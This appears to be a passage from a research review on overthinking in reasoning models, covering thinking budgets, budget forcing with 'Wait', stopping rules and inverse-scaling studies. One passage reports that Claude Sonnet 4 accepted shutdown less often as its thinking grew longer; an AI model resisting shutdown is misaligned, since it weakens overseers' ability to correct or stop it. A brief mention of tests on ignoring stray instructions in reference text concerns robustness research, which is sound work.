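The models also seemed to estimate difficulty from superficial features. They thought longer when the answer was a number, even if the question only asked for a simple fact, and they used about 42 more tokens for each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question.

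### Trivial questions and basic arithmetic

*THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (Pu, Saxon and colleagues, 2025) presents DUMB500, a set of 500 questions that people can answer without effort, covering arithmetic, casual conversation, basic programming and small writing tasks. Among the models tested, those that wrote more did no better on the arithmetic and worse on the other three parts. This is weaker evidence than turning thinking on and off in the same model, because the models differ in other ways too. The grading of conversation and writing also included conciseness, so long answers could lose points just for being long.

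The same paper introduces ThoughtTerminator, a method for limiting thinking without retraining the model. It predicts a question's difficulty, sets a token budget, and interrupts the reasoning at least every 250 tokens to state how much of the budget is left. If the budget runs out, it forces an answer. Across five reasoning models, this cut excess tokens by 76–91%, where excess is measured against the shortest correct answer from any model. Accuracy rose for weaker models and fell for stronger ones, with all five ending between 79% and 81%. The smallest model rose from 50% to 80%, while QwQ-32B fell from 94% to 80%.

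*LLMTHINKBENCH* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on 14 basic tasks, such as adding, sorting and finding the largest number in a list. A program generated new questions for each test, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 78.9% with 378 tokens per answer. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a version trained to reason at length, scored 69.5% with 6,780. When the researchers limited that version to 1,024 tokens, its accuracy fell to 44.3%. A model used to long reasoning may hit the limit before it states an answer, so this drop does not show that the arithmetic needed thousands of tokens. The two models were also trained separately, and the training could have lowered accuracy for reasons unrelated to length.

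*SyntaxBench* (2026) gives models simple tasks involving the characters in a text, such as finding the longest string. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 89.9% with thinking off and 81.9% with it on. The paper attributes the drop to long reasoning introducing variation in the form of the answer, which does more harm than good once a model can already do the task. But thinking made little difference to Gemma4-31B, and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which always thinks, scored over 99% on two of the tasks when given four examples.

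### Recalling facts

Thinking might seem useless for a question such as where the band Oasis played its first show, because there are no steps to work through. Zhang and colleagues found little benefit on SimpleQA, a set of short but obscure factual questions. Thinking raised the largest Qwen3 model's accuracy from 12.8% to 15.0%, a gain of nine correct answers out of 400, and lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 8.8% to 7.3%, a loss of six.

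Results from 2026 show larger gains, which depend on whether the model has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they showed it the original text up to where the fact appears and asked it to supply the rest without thinking. They then asked four questions about the fact, two of them reversed, such as which band played its first show at a given club. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it usually answered each of the four correctly.

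GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. In models trained to think, turning thinking on recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. It also produced correct answers for 5–20% of the facts they had not stored, though some of those answers may have been inferences or good guesses. Thinking therefore mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. The gains were larger for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro's recall rose by 20 points for facts from the least-visited pages and by 11 for those from the most-visited.

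These figures may overstate the benefit for any one question, because a model that fails one of the four versions counts as not knowing the fact. Most facts also needed no thinking. But a router that estimates difficulty from the number of steps would miss the questions where thinking helps recall.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied why thinking helps by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think", repeated to the same length. On a corrected version of SimpleQA, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2%, while ordinary thinking reached 27.9%. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain did not come just from being in thinking mode. The extra tokens seem to give the model room for computation that does not depend on their meaning. But filler beyond about 2,000 tokens made results worse.

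The content of the reasoning also matters. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered incorrectly with thinking off, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. The researchers then removed the statement that revealed the answer and gave the model the rest of the list with thinking off, and it answered correctly again. Across the whole test, such lists of related facts produced most of the benefit of thinking and were much shorter than the original reasoning.

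Gekhman and colleagues found that thinking also improved Qwen3-32B, which did slightly worse with thinking in the earlier SimpleQA test. The results differ partly because Gekhman and colleagues drew up to 100 answers per question and counted how often at least one was right. The gains were often larger with more attempts. A user who gets one answer, or cannot tell which of several is right, would benefit less. Models may also have been trained less to reason about facts than about mathematics. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found that telling gpt-oss-20b to think step by step added just over one point on two sets of factual questions and nothing on MATH.

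Thinking can also cause recall errors, because the model may invent the related facts. On the corrected SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 41.4% of the time when every fact in its reasoning was true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of this gap arises because harder questions lead to both more invented facts and more wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared different attempts at the same question, the gap was smaller but still present.

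## Making a model think past its first right answer

Comparing a model's answers with thinking on and off doesn't show what happens when it keeps thinking after reaching the right answer. A model's longer answers are usually wrong more often than its shorter ones, but this would be true even if length did no harm, because models both write more and make more mistakes on hard questions.

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions in 1,000 tokens each and gets 95 right, then answers 100 hard questions in 8,000 tokens each and gets 50 right. Its long answers are wrong ten times as often as its short ones, even if changing the length of any answer would not affect whether it is right.

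Comparing several attempts at the same question removes this problem. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) did this for the reasoning models QwQ, R1 and LIMO, and found that right answers were often shorter than wrong ones. The longer attempts also contained more instances of "wait", a sign that the model was revising its work. But it is still unclear whether the extra length causes the errors, because a model that makes an early mistake may notice that something is wrong and write more while trying to fix it.

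To settle this, researchers have to control the length of the reasoning themselves. They can force a model to continue when it is about to stop, or cut a finished chain of reasoning at successive points and make the model answer at each one.

### Forcing a model to continue

The usual way to force a model to continue is budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *s1*. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model to produce s1-32B. Software controls how long s1-32B thinks. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker that ends thinking, and the model has to answer. To lengthen it, the software blocks that marker and inserts "Wait", and the model continues reasoning.

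Forcing a model to keep reasoning can help. When asked how many times the letter r appears in "raspberry", s1-32B first counted two. After "Wait" was added to its reasoning, it counted again and found three. This technique, called budget forcing, raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30. On MATH500, where it already scored 92.6%, the gain was 0.4 points. The improvement on AIME levelled off by the sixth forced continuation, and Muennighoff and colleagues warn that blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often can send the model into repetitive loops.

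Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, pushed the technique much further. They used three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on R1's outputs, and tested them on GSM8K, MATH500 and AIME 2024. In all nine combinations, accuracy rose at first and then fell. The smallest model's results on GSM8K were:

| Average thinking tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
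| 385 (the model stops by itself) | 82.2% |
| 1,100 | 87.3% |
| 15,980 | 70.3% |

The first part of the curve shows underthinking. When this small model chose when to stop, it stopped too early on grade-school problems. Another 715 tokens per question raised its accuracy by 5.1 points, or about 14,000 tokens per additional right answer. The next 14,880 tokens per question lowered accuracy by 17 points. On MATH500, the same model scored 83.2% when it stopped by itself after 2,657 tokens, about 1.5 points more at 4,983 tokens, and 78.3% at 16,109.

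### More thinking as more randomness

Ghosal and colleagues argue that the early gains are an illusion. They contend that forced thinking makes the model's answers more varied without improving its reasoning, and that more variety helps at first but then hurts.

They illustrate this with a simple model in which answers are points on a line. The model's answers follow a bell curve, and an answer scores more the closer it is to the right one, also along a bell curve. The average score is then

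average score = 1/√(2πv) × e^(−d²/(2v))

where d is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and v is the variance of the answers plus the variance of the scoring curve. The score is highest when v equals d². If the model is usually wrong, with d = 3, raising v from 2 to 9 lifts the average score from 0.030 to 0.081, because more answers land near the right one by chance. Raising v further to 50 lowers the score to 0.052, because the answers are now scattered everywhere. If the model's average answer is already right, d is 0 and any extra variety lowers the score. On this account, an easy question has nothing to gain from forced thinking.

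To check whether answers became more varied, the researchers sampled several after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is zero when all the answers are the same and rises as they spread out. For the smallest model on MATH500, entropy rose from 0.02 to 0.12 while accuracy improved, then to 3.0 as accuracy fell.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. An entropy of 3.0 corresponds to about 20 equally likely answers, which is hard to reconcile with a model that is still right 78% of the time. The measure probably also counts differences in how the model words an answer. The analogy is imperfect too, since in mathematics a number close to the right one is still wrong. And the rise from 82.2% to 87.3% is a real improvement for a user who receives one answer, whatever caused it.

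Whatever the explanation, the researchers got better results by using the same 16,000 tokens per GSM8K question for independent attempts, about 40 of normal length, and taking a majority vote. This raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10.1 points over normal thinking, to about 92%, whereas one long forced chain lowered it by nearly 12 points. A mistake in one independent attempt cannot carry over to another, and the vote discards stray answers.

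### Fixed token budgets

Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, used budget forcing on two larger models, s1-32B and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. They set 32 budgets from 500 to 16,000 thinking tokens. If a model tried to stop early, they added "Wait", and when the budget ran out, they forced an answer. The AIME problems came from 2024 and 2025.

| Thinking tokens | R1, AIME | s1, AIME | R1, GPQA |
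|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 37.8% | 33.2% | 41.4% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% | 41.8% | 48.2% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% | 47.1% | 54.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% | 47.6% | 54.9% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 45.8% | 53.1% |

The best token budget depended on difficulty. Accuracy peaked at about 1,500 tokens on the two easiest levels of MATH500 and at about 8,000 on the hardest. A single budget for all questions would therefore be too large for the easy ones or too small for the hard ones.

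Accuracy clearly flattens in these results, but it is unclear whether it declines. R1's drop of 0.9 points on AIME is about half a problem out of 60. The models gave only one answer per problem at each budget, so accuracy could change only in steps of 1.7 points, and the published figures do not fit those steps.

Zhou and colleagues also counted how often an answer changed between one budget and the next. They report that from about 7,000 tokens onward, R1 changed more AIME answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. These counts deserve little weight, because R1's accuracy on the same problems kept rising until 12,000 tokens, which cannot happen if it was losing more right answers than it gained.

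They also propose subtracting a price for tokens from accuracy:

value = accuracy − λ × (tokens / 16,000)

With λ = 0.5, R1's value on AIME is highest at 4,000 tokens, where it is 0.465 − 0.125 = 0.34. At 12,000 tokens, where accuracy peaks, the value is only 0.18. Zhou and colleagues put the best budget at about 6,000 tokens, but their accuracy figures give a slightly lower value there than at 4,000. Even a modest token penalty therefore moves the best stopping point far below the accuracy peak, whether or not the later decline in accuracy is real.

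### What "Wait" does to a model

Forced continuation removes the confound between length and difficulty, because the researcher sets the length and tests every question at every length. However, it also makes the model continue past the point where it would have stopped, perhaps because it had finished. In a chain of reasoning, the word "Wait" also often comes before a correction, so a model that reads it after a right answer may treat it as a sign that the answer is wrong.

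Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that models mostly repeat themselves after "Wait". A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs scored 77.8% on AIME 2024 whether "Wait" was added zero, one or two times. It kept its answer about 98% of the time, and after the second "Wait" more than half of its responses repeated the previous one word for word.

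Other models alternated between right and wrong answers. In one of Wu's examples, a model answers that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, corrects itself after one "Wait", and returns to the wrong answer after another. The accuracy of s1-32B rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth because its answer to a single problem kept changing. Without an answer key, nobody can tell which "Wait" to stop at.

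Wu also argues that accuracy rises in budget-forcing curves mainly because the short budgets force the model to answer before it has finished. Relaxing such a limit restores the accuracy lost by stopping early, whereas adding "Wait" makes the model continue a chain it had already finished. This argument applies to most of the rise that Zhou and colleagues measured.

Making newer models continue can also fail to help. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B with a 4,000-token limit, then used "Wait" to make it continue. The model wrote more but did not regain the usual benefits of longer thinking.

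The fall to 70.3% on GSM8K is a poor guide to ordinary use because the model was repeatedly interrupted and wrote over 40 times as much as it normally would. Zhou and colleagues tried to address this by examining 312 answers in which R1 had written more than 8,000 tokens without being pushed to continue. Accuracy was 52.1% for answers of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens and 47.3% for those of 12,000 to 16,000. But the longest answers probably went to the hardest problems, so sorting natural answers by length brings back the original confound.

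### Cutting a finished chain

Cutting a natural reasoning chain avoids most of this interference. The model writes and stops as it normally would, and researchers then force an answer at earlier points in the chain. All the reasoning is the model's own, and researchers compare each chain only with shorter pieces of the same chain.

Caldarella and colleagues forced an answer at each cut by adding the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem", followed by the opening of an answer. They mainly tested models that reason about images, then repeated the experiment with two text models, Qwen3 and InternS1. The last column of the table shows what accuracy would have been if every chain had stopped at the first cut that produced the right answer.

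| Model and test | No thinking | Full chain | First right cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
| VL-Rethinker, questions about diagrams | 82.4% | 83.6% | 90.7% |

The diagram questions come closest to being easy. Thinking added 1.2 points on these questions, but on 7.1% of them VL-Rethinker's final answer was wrong even though it had answered correctly when its reasoning was cut off earlier.

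A separate model classified the mistakes in 4,842 reasoning chains where an image-reasoning model had switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Most of the mistakes were misreadings of the image or logical errors. Arithmetic was never the most common cause for any model on any test. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It then changed its answer to herring, even though herring would increase according to its own explanation.

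The last column of the table can only be computed with an answer key, and lucky guesses can inflate its figures. Qwen3's chains on AIME 2025 averaged 372 steps, and AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. If each cut produced an independent blind guess, 372 guesses would include the right answer about 31% of the time. But successive cuts of one chain are far from independent, and the right answer first appeared after about 30 steps on average, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The column still overstates the accuracy a model could have achieved, because it counts right answers that appeared anywhere in the chain, and the model has no answer key to identify them.

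Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easiest. Yet models lost right answers 24% of the time on questions without answer options, compared with 11% on multiple-choice questions. This is reasonable evidence that guessing does not fully explain the effect, but the two formats also contain different questions, and harder questions with longer chains of reasoning give a model more chances to change its answer.

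### Six models, sixteen answers at every cut

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, published in October 2026, used six open models, which wrote 16 chains for each of 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. The researchers cut each chain about every 256 tokens and drew 16 answers at each cut to reduce the role of luck. They compared the share of correct answers at the best cut in each chain with the share at its end.

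On average, accuracy at the end was 9.03 points below the best cut. The gap ranged from 5.64 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 to 13.40 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs. It also varied a great deal between tests:

| Test | Accuracy with full thinking | Share of thinking after the best cut | Gap between best cut and end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.83 points |
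| AIME 2024–2026 | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.88 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.42 points |
| GPQA | 63.2% | 61.4% | 16.98 points |

MATH500, the easiest set, had the most unnecessary thinking and the smallest loss of accuracy. So overthinking mostly wastes compute on easy questions, and more often reduces accuracy on harder ones. This difference is partly arithmetic, because a model that ends up right 95% of the time can have abandoned a right answer on at most 5% of questions.

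Thinking as a whole still improved accuracy considerably. When the researchers cut the chains before the first step, average accuracy was 36%, about half the accuracy with full thinking. Even on MATH500, it was only 69%.

However, the model could write up to 4,096 tokens of answer at each cut, which left room for more reasoning. The count of thinking tokens may therefore understate the computation used to reach a right answer at an early cut.

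### How much of the gap is hindsight

Picking the best cut after seeing the results overstates the gap. The accuracy at each cut is estimated from 16 answers, and the highest of many such estimates is usually too high by chance.

A gap can appear even when the model has not overthought. Suppose a model answers an easy question correctly 97% of the time at every cut, so further thinking has no effect on its accuracy. All 16 answers will be right at about 61% of the cuts. In a chain with 20 cuts, the best one will almost certainly score 100%, and the gap will average three points. If the true accuracy is 50% at every cut, the best of 20 cuts will score about 73%, for a gap of 23 points.

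The researchers tested how much this matters by recomputing the gap with fewer answers per cut:

| Answers per cut | Average gap |
|---|---|
| 4 | 11.07 points |
| 8 | 9.87 points |
| 12 | 9.34 points |
| 16 | 9.03 points |

The gap shrinks as the estimates improve, so part of it is noise. The four figures fall almost exactly on a straight line when plotted against 1/√n, where n is the number of answers per cut. Sampling error usually shrinks at that rate. Extending the line to an unlimited number of answers leaves a gap of about seven points. This rough extrapolation suggests that noise accounts for about two of the nine points.

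Not all of the remaining seven points are recoverable, because a chain can pass through a promising stage by chance, and choosing that stage separately for every chain benefits from that luck. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* also calculates what perfect hindsight could achieve under tighter restrictions. Full thinking scored 72.3% in this comparison.

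| What can vary | Highest accuracy | Share of thinking tokens needed to match full thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to think at all, chosen per question | 73% | 71% |
| A token limit, chosen per question | 76% | 35% |
| A stopping point, chosen per chain | 81% | 14% |

When all 16 chains for a question must share a token limit, the possible gain in accuracy falls from about nine points to about four. If the only choice is between full thinking and none, the gain falls below one point. The possible compute savings remain large in every row, so they are a stronger reason to stop early than the gain in accuracy.

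### What a usable stopping rule recovers

A practical stopping rule has to work without an answer key. Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping their image-reasoning models once the forced answer had stayed the same for several steps in a row.

| Stop after | Accuracy | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own stopping point | 66.5% | 17.2 |
| Five steps with the same answer | 64.3% | 8.9 |
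| Two steps with the same answer | 63.2% | 5.1 |

The rule cut reasoning by at least half, but it lowered accuracy, while perfect stopping would have raised it. A stable answer can be wrong, and some chains that settle on a wrong answer would have corrected it later. The paper also reports that the share of chains losing a right answer rose from 10.1% to 18.4% with the five-step rule, which is inconsistent with the paper's own definition. Accuracy and this share add up to the proportion of chains that were right at any point, and stopping the same chains sooner cannot increase that total.

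Other rules have had similar results. The October 2026 paper adapts three published methods, one for each row of its hindsight table. The first predicts whether a question needs thinking, the second predicts a token limit, and the third stops when the model's probability of ending its thinking is high enough. All three fell short of what hindsight could achieve. Zhou and colleagues report that stopping at signs such as hesitation and changing answers kept 97% of peak accuracy with 60% of the compute.

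At least one exception appears in Zhang and colleagues' tests on hard date questions, where stopping after two verifications made the largest Qwen3 model more accurate but the 32-billion-parameter model less accurate. A stopping rule can therefore recover lost accuracy, but it has to suit the model and the task. Stopping rules more dependably save the compute wasted on overthinking.

### Corrections against spoiled answers

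The same extra thinking can help on one set of questions and hurt on another, because the answers it repairs have to outnumber the ones it spoils. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, followed this balance over several rounds, in models that answer a question, see their answer and then answer again. Suppose each round repairs a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share d of the right ones. If a model starts with accuracy p₀ and these shares stay the same from round to round, its accuracy after t rounds is

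pₜ = L + (1 − r − d)ᵗ × (p₀ − L), where L = r / (r + d)

Accuracy drifts towards the limit L, so it rises on sets of questions where it starts below L and falls on sets where it starts above.

Suppose, for illustration, that each round of further thinking corrects 30% of wrong answers and spoils 2% of right ones. Over many rounds, accuracy approaches 0.30 / 0.32, or about 94%.

| Rounds of extra thinking | Easy set | Hard set |
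|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 96.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 | 95.3% | 73.5% |
| 3 | 94.8% | 80.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 87.4% |
| 10 | 93.8% | 92.8% |

In 1,000 easy questions, the first round corrects 9 of the 30 wrong answers and spoils about 19 of the 970 right ones. In 1,000 hard questions, it corrects 150 and spoils 10. Although the model is 15 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, accuracy on the easy set still falls. To avoid lowering accuracy there, a round would have to spoil fewer than 1% of right answers.

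Yang and colleagues tested the theory on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, by re-asking each question for five rounds. They estimated r and d from a single round, and the predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. When they gave the models a perfect checker, so that no right answer was changed to a wrong one, accuracy rose towards 100%.

Real rates vary with difficulty, though, so one pair of rates cannot describe both easy and hard questions. If a model nearly always gets a question right, it will usually reach the same answer again, and spoiling should be rare. Correction depends on why the model was wrong, since an arithmetic slip is easy to catch but a missing fact or a wrong method tends to remain after every check. Kang and colleagues found that R1-0528's later checks removed a far larger share of its errors on MATH500 than on AIME 2025. Its accuracy on MATH500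 rose even though it started above the 94% limit in the illustration, so accuracy that starts at 97% doesn't have to fall with more thinking.

Differences between questions can also produce the rise and fall in accuracy that Ghosal and colleagues found. With a single pair of rates like those in the illustration, accuracy moves steadily towards its limit. In a mixed set, it can rise and then fall if the model quickly corrects its answers to a few questions and slowly replaces correct answers with wrong ones on many others. The rates may also change as a chain of reasoning grows. Yang and colleagues kept them stable by showing the model only its latest answer, whereas a reasoning model continues from everything it has written, including its earlier mistakes.

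## Simple counting questions with irrelevant details

On ordinary easy questions, overthinking mostly wastes tokens and lowers accuracy only slightly. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for easy questions that show inverse scaling, meaning that accuracy clearly falls as a model uses more inference compute. They wrote most of the questions themselves. They did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program, released the paper in July 2025 and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* that December.

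### Counting two fruits

A typical question begins "You have an apple and an orange" and ends by asking how many fruits you have. In between, the researchers put one to five irrelevant details. The answer is always two. In the number version, a friend gives you a riddle with a 61% probability that the fruits are a Red Delicious apple and a Navel orange. In the code version, a friend runs some Python and says it is related to the fruits. One example divides the factorial of 3 by the greatest common divisor of 8 and 12 and rounds down, which gives 1. Each version has 2,500 questions.

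In their controlled set-up, Gema and colleagues varied the length of thinking by giving models budgets of up to 16,384 thinking tokens in the prompt and telling them to use every token. For OpenAI's models, they used the low, medium and high effort settings instead. They also ran the other models with no thinking. They averaged accuracy over all the questions at each budget.

In the natural set-up, the prompt included an instruction to think step by step but did not mention a budget. Each model answered every question five times. The researchers ranked the five answers to each question by length, then compared accuracy across the shortest answers, the second-shortest, and so on. Every question appeared once at each rank, so the longer answers did not come disproportionately from hard questions.

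All nine models answered the number questions almost perfectly with little or no thinking. The table shows what happened as they thought for longer.

| Model | Numbers, controlled | Numbers, natural | Code, controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Falls from nearly 100% to 85–90% | Similar fall | Falls from nearly 100% to about 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 | Falls | Falls | Falls |
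| OpenAI o3 | Stays near 100% | Stays near 100% | Rises, but stays below Opus 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No clear trend | Falls from 70% to 30% with five details | Stable |
| Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | Rises, then levels off | Falls | Mixed |

Opus 4 already answered almost every question correctly, so extra thinking could hardly improve its accuracy. On the number questions, extra thinking changed 10–15% of its right answers to wrong ones.

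The OpenAI models handled the irrelevant numbers much better than the irrelevant code. On the code questions, they were less accurate than Opus 4, even after Opus 4's accuracy had fallen.

### How a model returns to the distraction

One question describes a board game and a video game, with a 13% chance that they are imported and a 61% probability for a detail about who gave them. A friend also says that there are probably no more than 38 games and that the number is probably divisible by 2. With thinking off, Opus 4 answered "two".

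With the largest budget, Opus 4 first listed the two games and wrote that it was overcomplicating the problem. It then described the exact percentages as "intriguing" and looked for a hidden relationship between them, trying 13 × 2 = 26, which is even and below 38. It returned to the plain reading, which gives two games, but then went back to the percentages and answered 26. In its final explanation, it wrote that the word "calculate" called for using the numbers mathematically.

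This is a clear case of harmful overthinking, since the model reached the right answer twice and dropped it both times. Gema and colleagues saw the same pattern in both set-ups. In most prompts the details do matter, and the researchers point out that trying to use them all may be desirable behaviour.

Familiar wording can mislead a model too. The researchers wrote 812 trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes. In one, the model is given the odds that two people in a room share a birthday and has to say how many rooms there are. The models often named the paradox and tried to apply its solution. Adding irrelevant details raised accuracy, most of all for o3, probably because the details made the paradox harder to recognise.

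### Predicting students' grades

In the grades task, the model predicts a student's grade from 0 to 10 using real survey data on their stress level, gender, and daily hours of study, sleep, exercise and other activities. Study hours have a correlation of 0.73 with grades. Sleep has a correlation of −0.10, so it does little to help predict them.

For one student with a grade of 7.3, Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without thinking. With a budget of 1,024 tokens it predicted 6.7, and with 16,384 it predicted 5. The longer reasoning dwelt on the student's short sleep and nine hours of daily exercise. Across 500 students, the correlations changed in the same direction:

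| Correlation for Opus 4 | No thinking | Smallest budget | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted grade and study hours | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Predicted grade and sleep | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Predicted grade and actual grade | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

About 60% of the decline in the last row came from turning thinking on, and most of the rest came with the next increase in budget. Further increases made little difference. The predictions were poor even with thinking off, so this task is harder than counting two fruits.

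Giving the models sixteen examples of other students with their grades nearly stopped longer thinking from making their predictions worse. With these examples, the correlation between predicted and actual grades was 0.64 without thinking and 0.62 with the largest thinking budget. Only o3-mini, of the nine models, still got worse with longer thinking. When the models were simply told that study hours are often the best predictor, most still got worse with longer thinking because they then relied too heavily on study hours.

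### Five failure modes

Gema and colleagues group their results into five failure modes and link some of them to particular model families, but the failures don't divide neatly by family. R1, for example, had the largest loss from irrelevant numbers, although the paper presents distraction mainly as a weakness of Claude models.

| Failure mode | Models | Evidence from controlled length |
|---|---|---|
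| Irrelevant details distract the model | Claude models, and open models in the natural set-up | Yes, for Claude |
| The model applies a memorised solution to a familiar-looking question | OpenAI models, especially o3; also Opus 4 and R1 | Yes, for Opus 4 and R1 |
| Predictions shift to misleading features | Mainly Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, o3-mini and R1 | Yes |
| The model loses focus in logic puzzles | All nine | Little |
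| The model expresses more wish to keep running | Sonnet 4 | Yes |

The evidence about o3 and familiar questions mostly concerns how recognisable a question is, and does not show that longer thinking makes o3 worse.

In the logic puzzles, the model must use a list of clues to work out which of five to eight people in a row has a given characteristic. In the natural set-up, longer answers were less accurate for all nine models. In the controlled set-up, larger budgets raised overall accuracy for all three Claude models and o3-mini, and the other results were mostly noisy.

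The evidence for the last failure mode comes from 953 questions about shutdown, such as how the model feels about a plan to unplug it. As thinking grew longer, the share of answers that accepted shutdown fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 and rose from 72% to 76% for o3. This is weak evidence about answer quality, because a question about feelings has no answer key, but it shows that longer thinking can change a model's answer. Sonnet 4 often doubted whether its stated preference was real. Most results on the other 14 safety tests were flat or noisy.

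### Does confusion cause both the length and the error?

Ranking answers to the same question by length still does not show whether length causes the errors, because a reasoning failure during one attempt may make the answer both longer and wrong.

This effect can make accuracy appear to fall sharply with length even if length does no harm. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of getting confused on each attempt, and that confused attempts are always wrong and longer than the rest, which are always right. Its overall accuracy is 80%. If researchers rank five attempts by length, the shortest is right almost every time, but the longest is right only when the model avoids confusion in all five, which happens 33% of the time.

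Confusion could therefore account for most of R1's fall from 70% to 30%, especially since R1 showed no clear trend when the researchers set the budget. The same doubt applies to the natural results on logic puzzles. On the number questions, Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B even improved with a larger budget, while their longer natural answers were worse. Gema and colleagues suggest that models explore the puzzles less carefully without a budget, but confusion explains the difference at least as well.

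For the Claude results on counting and the main results on grades, the researchers set the budgets and averaged over every answer at each one, so confused attempts could not end up in the larger budgets just because they ran longer. If a larger budget makes confusion more likely, then confusion is how the extra thinking lowers accuracy.

However, the controlled prompt changes more than length, because requiring 16,384 tokens to count two fruits may suggest that the question is a trick. To test this, Gema and colleagues ran a third version, which told models they did not need to use the whole budget. All three Claude models still lost accuracy on the number questions, both in this version and in the natural set-up, which had no budget in the prompt. For Claude, the set-ups together compensate fairly well for the weaknesses of each one.

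### Questions built to find failures

Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to trigger inverse scaling and report that existing tests did not show it. Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini kept their accuracy with larger budgets on three sets of school arithmetic, including ASDIV and GSM8K, and on a version of GSM8K with irrelevant sentences added. But the models wrote fewer than 1,000 thinking tokens on these problems, so the tests provide little evidence about much longer thinking.

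The added details hurt accuracy when they looked usable in a calculation. When the researchers instead added remarks about philosophy or cognitive biases to the fruit questions, accuracy fell by two points at most.

To address the concern that the questions are artificial, Gema and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 200 questions with more natural wording for the journal version. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 still got worse with larger thinking budgets. However, the instructions for writing the new questions still asked for details that would lead a reader to overthink. The results show that longer thinking can spoil answers to trivial questions, but they don't provide an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

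In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary use by adding irrelevant material to 11 existing tests. An unrelated document in the prompt lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 84.4% to 72.0% on GPQA and from 87.7% to 81.3% on AIME 2025. When the prompt contained irrelevant material, longer answers were less accurate. But the models' answer lengths were not controlled in this comparison, so confusion could again explain both the extra length and the lower accuracy.

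*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) turns thinking on and off to test how it affects models' ability to ignore stray instructions inside a reference text. Thinking made Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters worse at this, while larger models seemed to benefit. Newer models may therefore be less easily distracted, but the counting results come from models released by mid-2025, and it is unclear whether current models still make the same mistakes.

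### Questions with a missing premise

When a question lacks information needed to answer it, the right response is a short statement of what is missing. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, asked DeepSeek-R1 for the value of *a* without giving any information about *a*. R1 generated thousands of tokens over several minutes before answering 2.

The researchers built four sets of such questions. They wrote 50 formulas with undefined variables and swapped the endings of 300 elementary word problems, so that a story about cookies might end by asking about pencils. They also removed a necessary fact from 582 GSM8K problems and 58 competition problems. The GSM8K results include:

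| Model | Tokens, complete question | Tokens, fact missing | Declined or asked for the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

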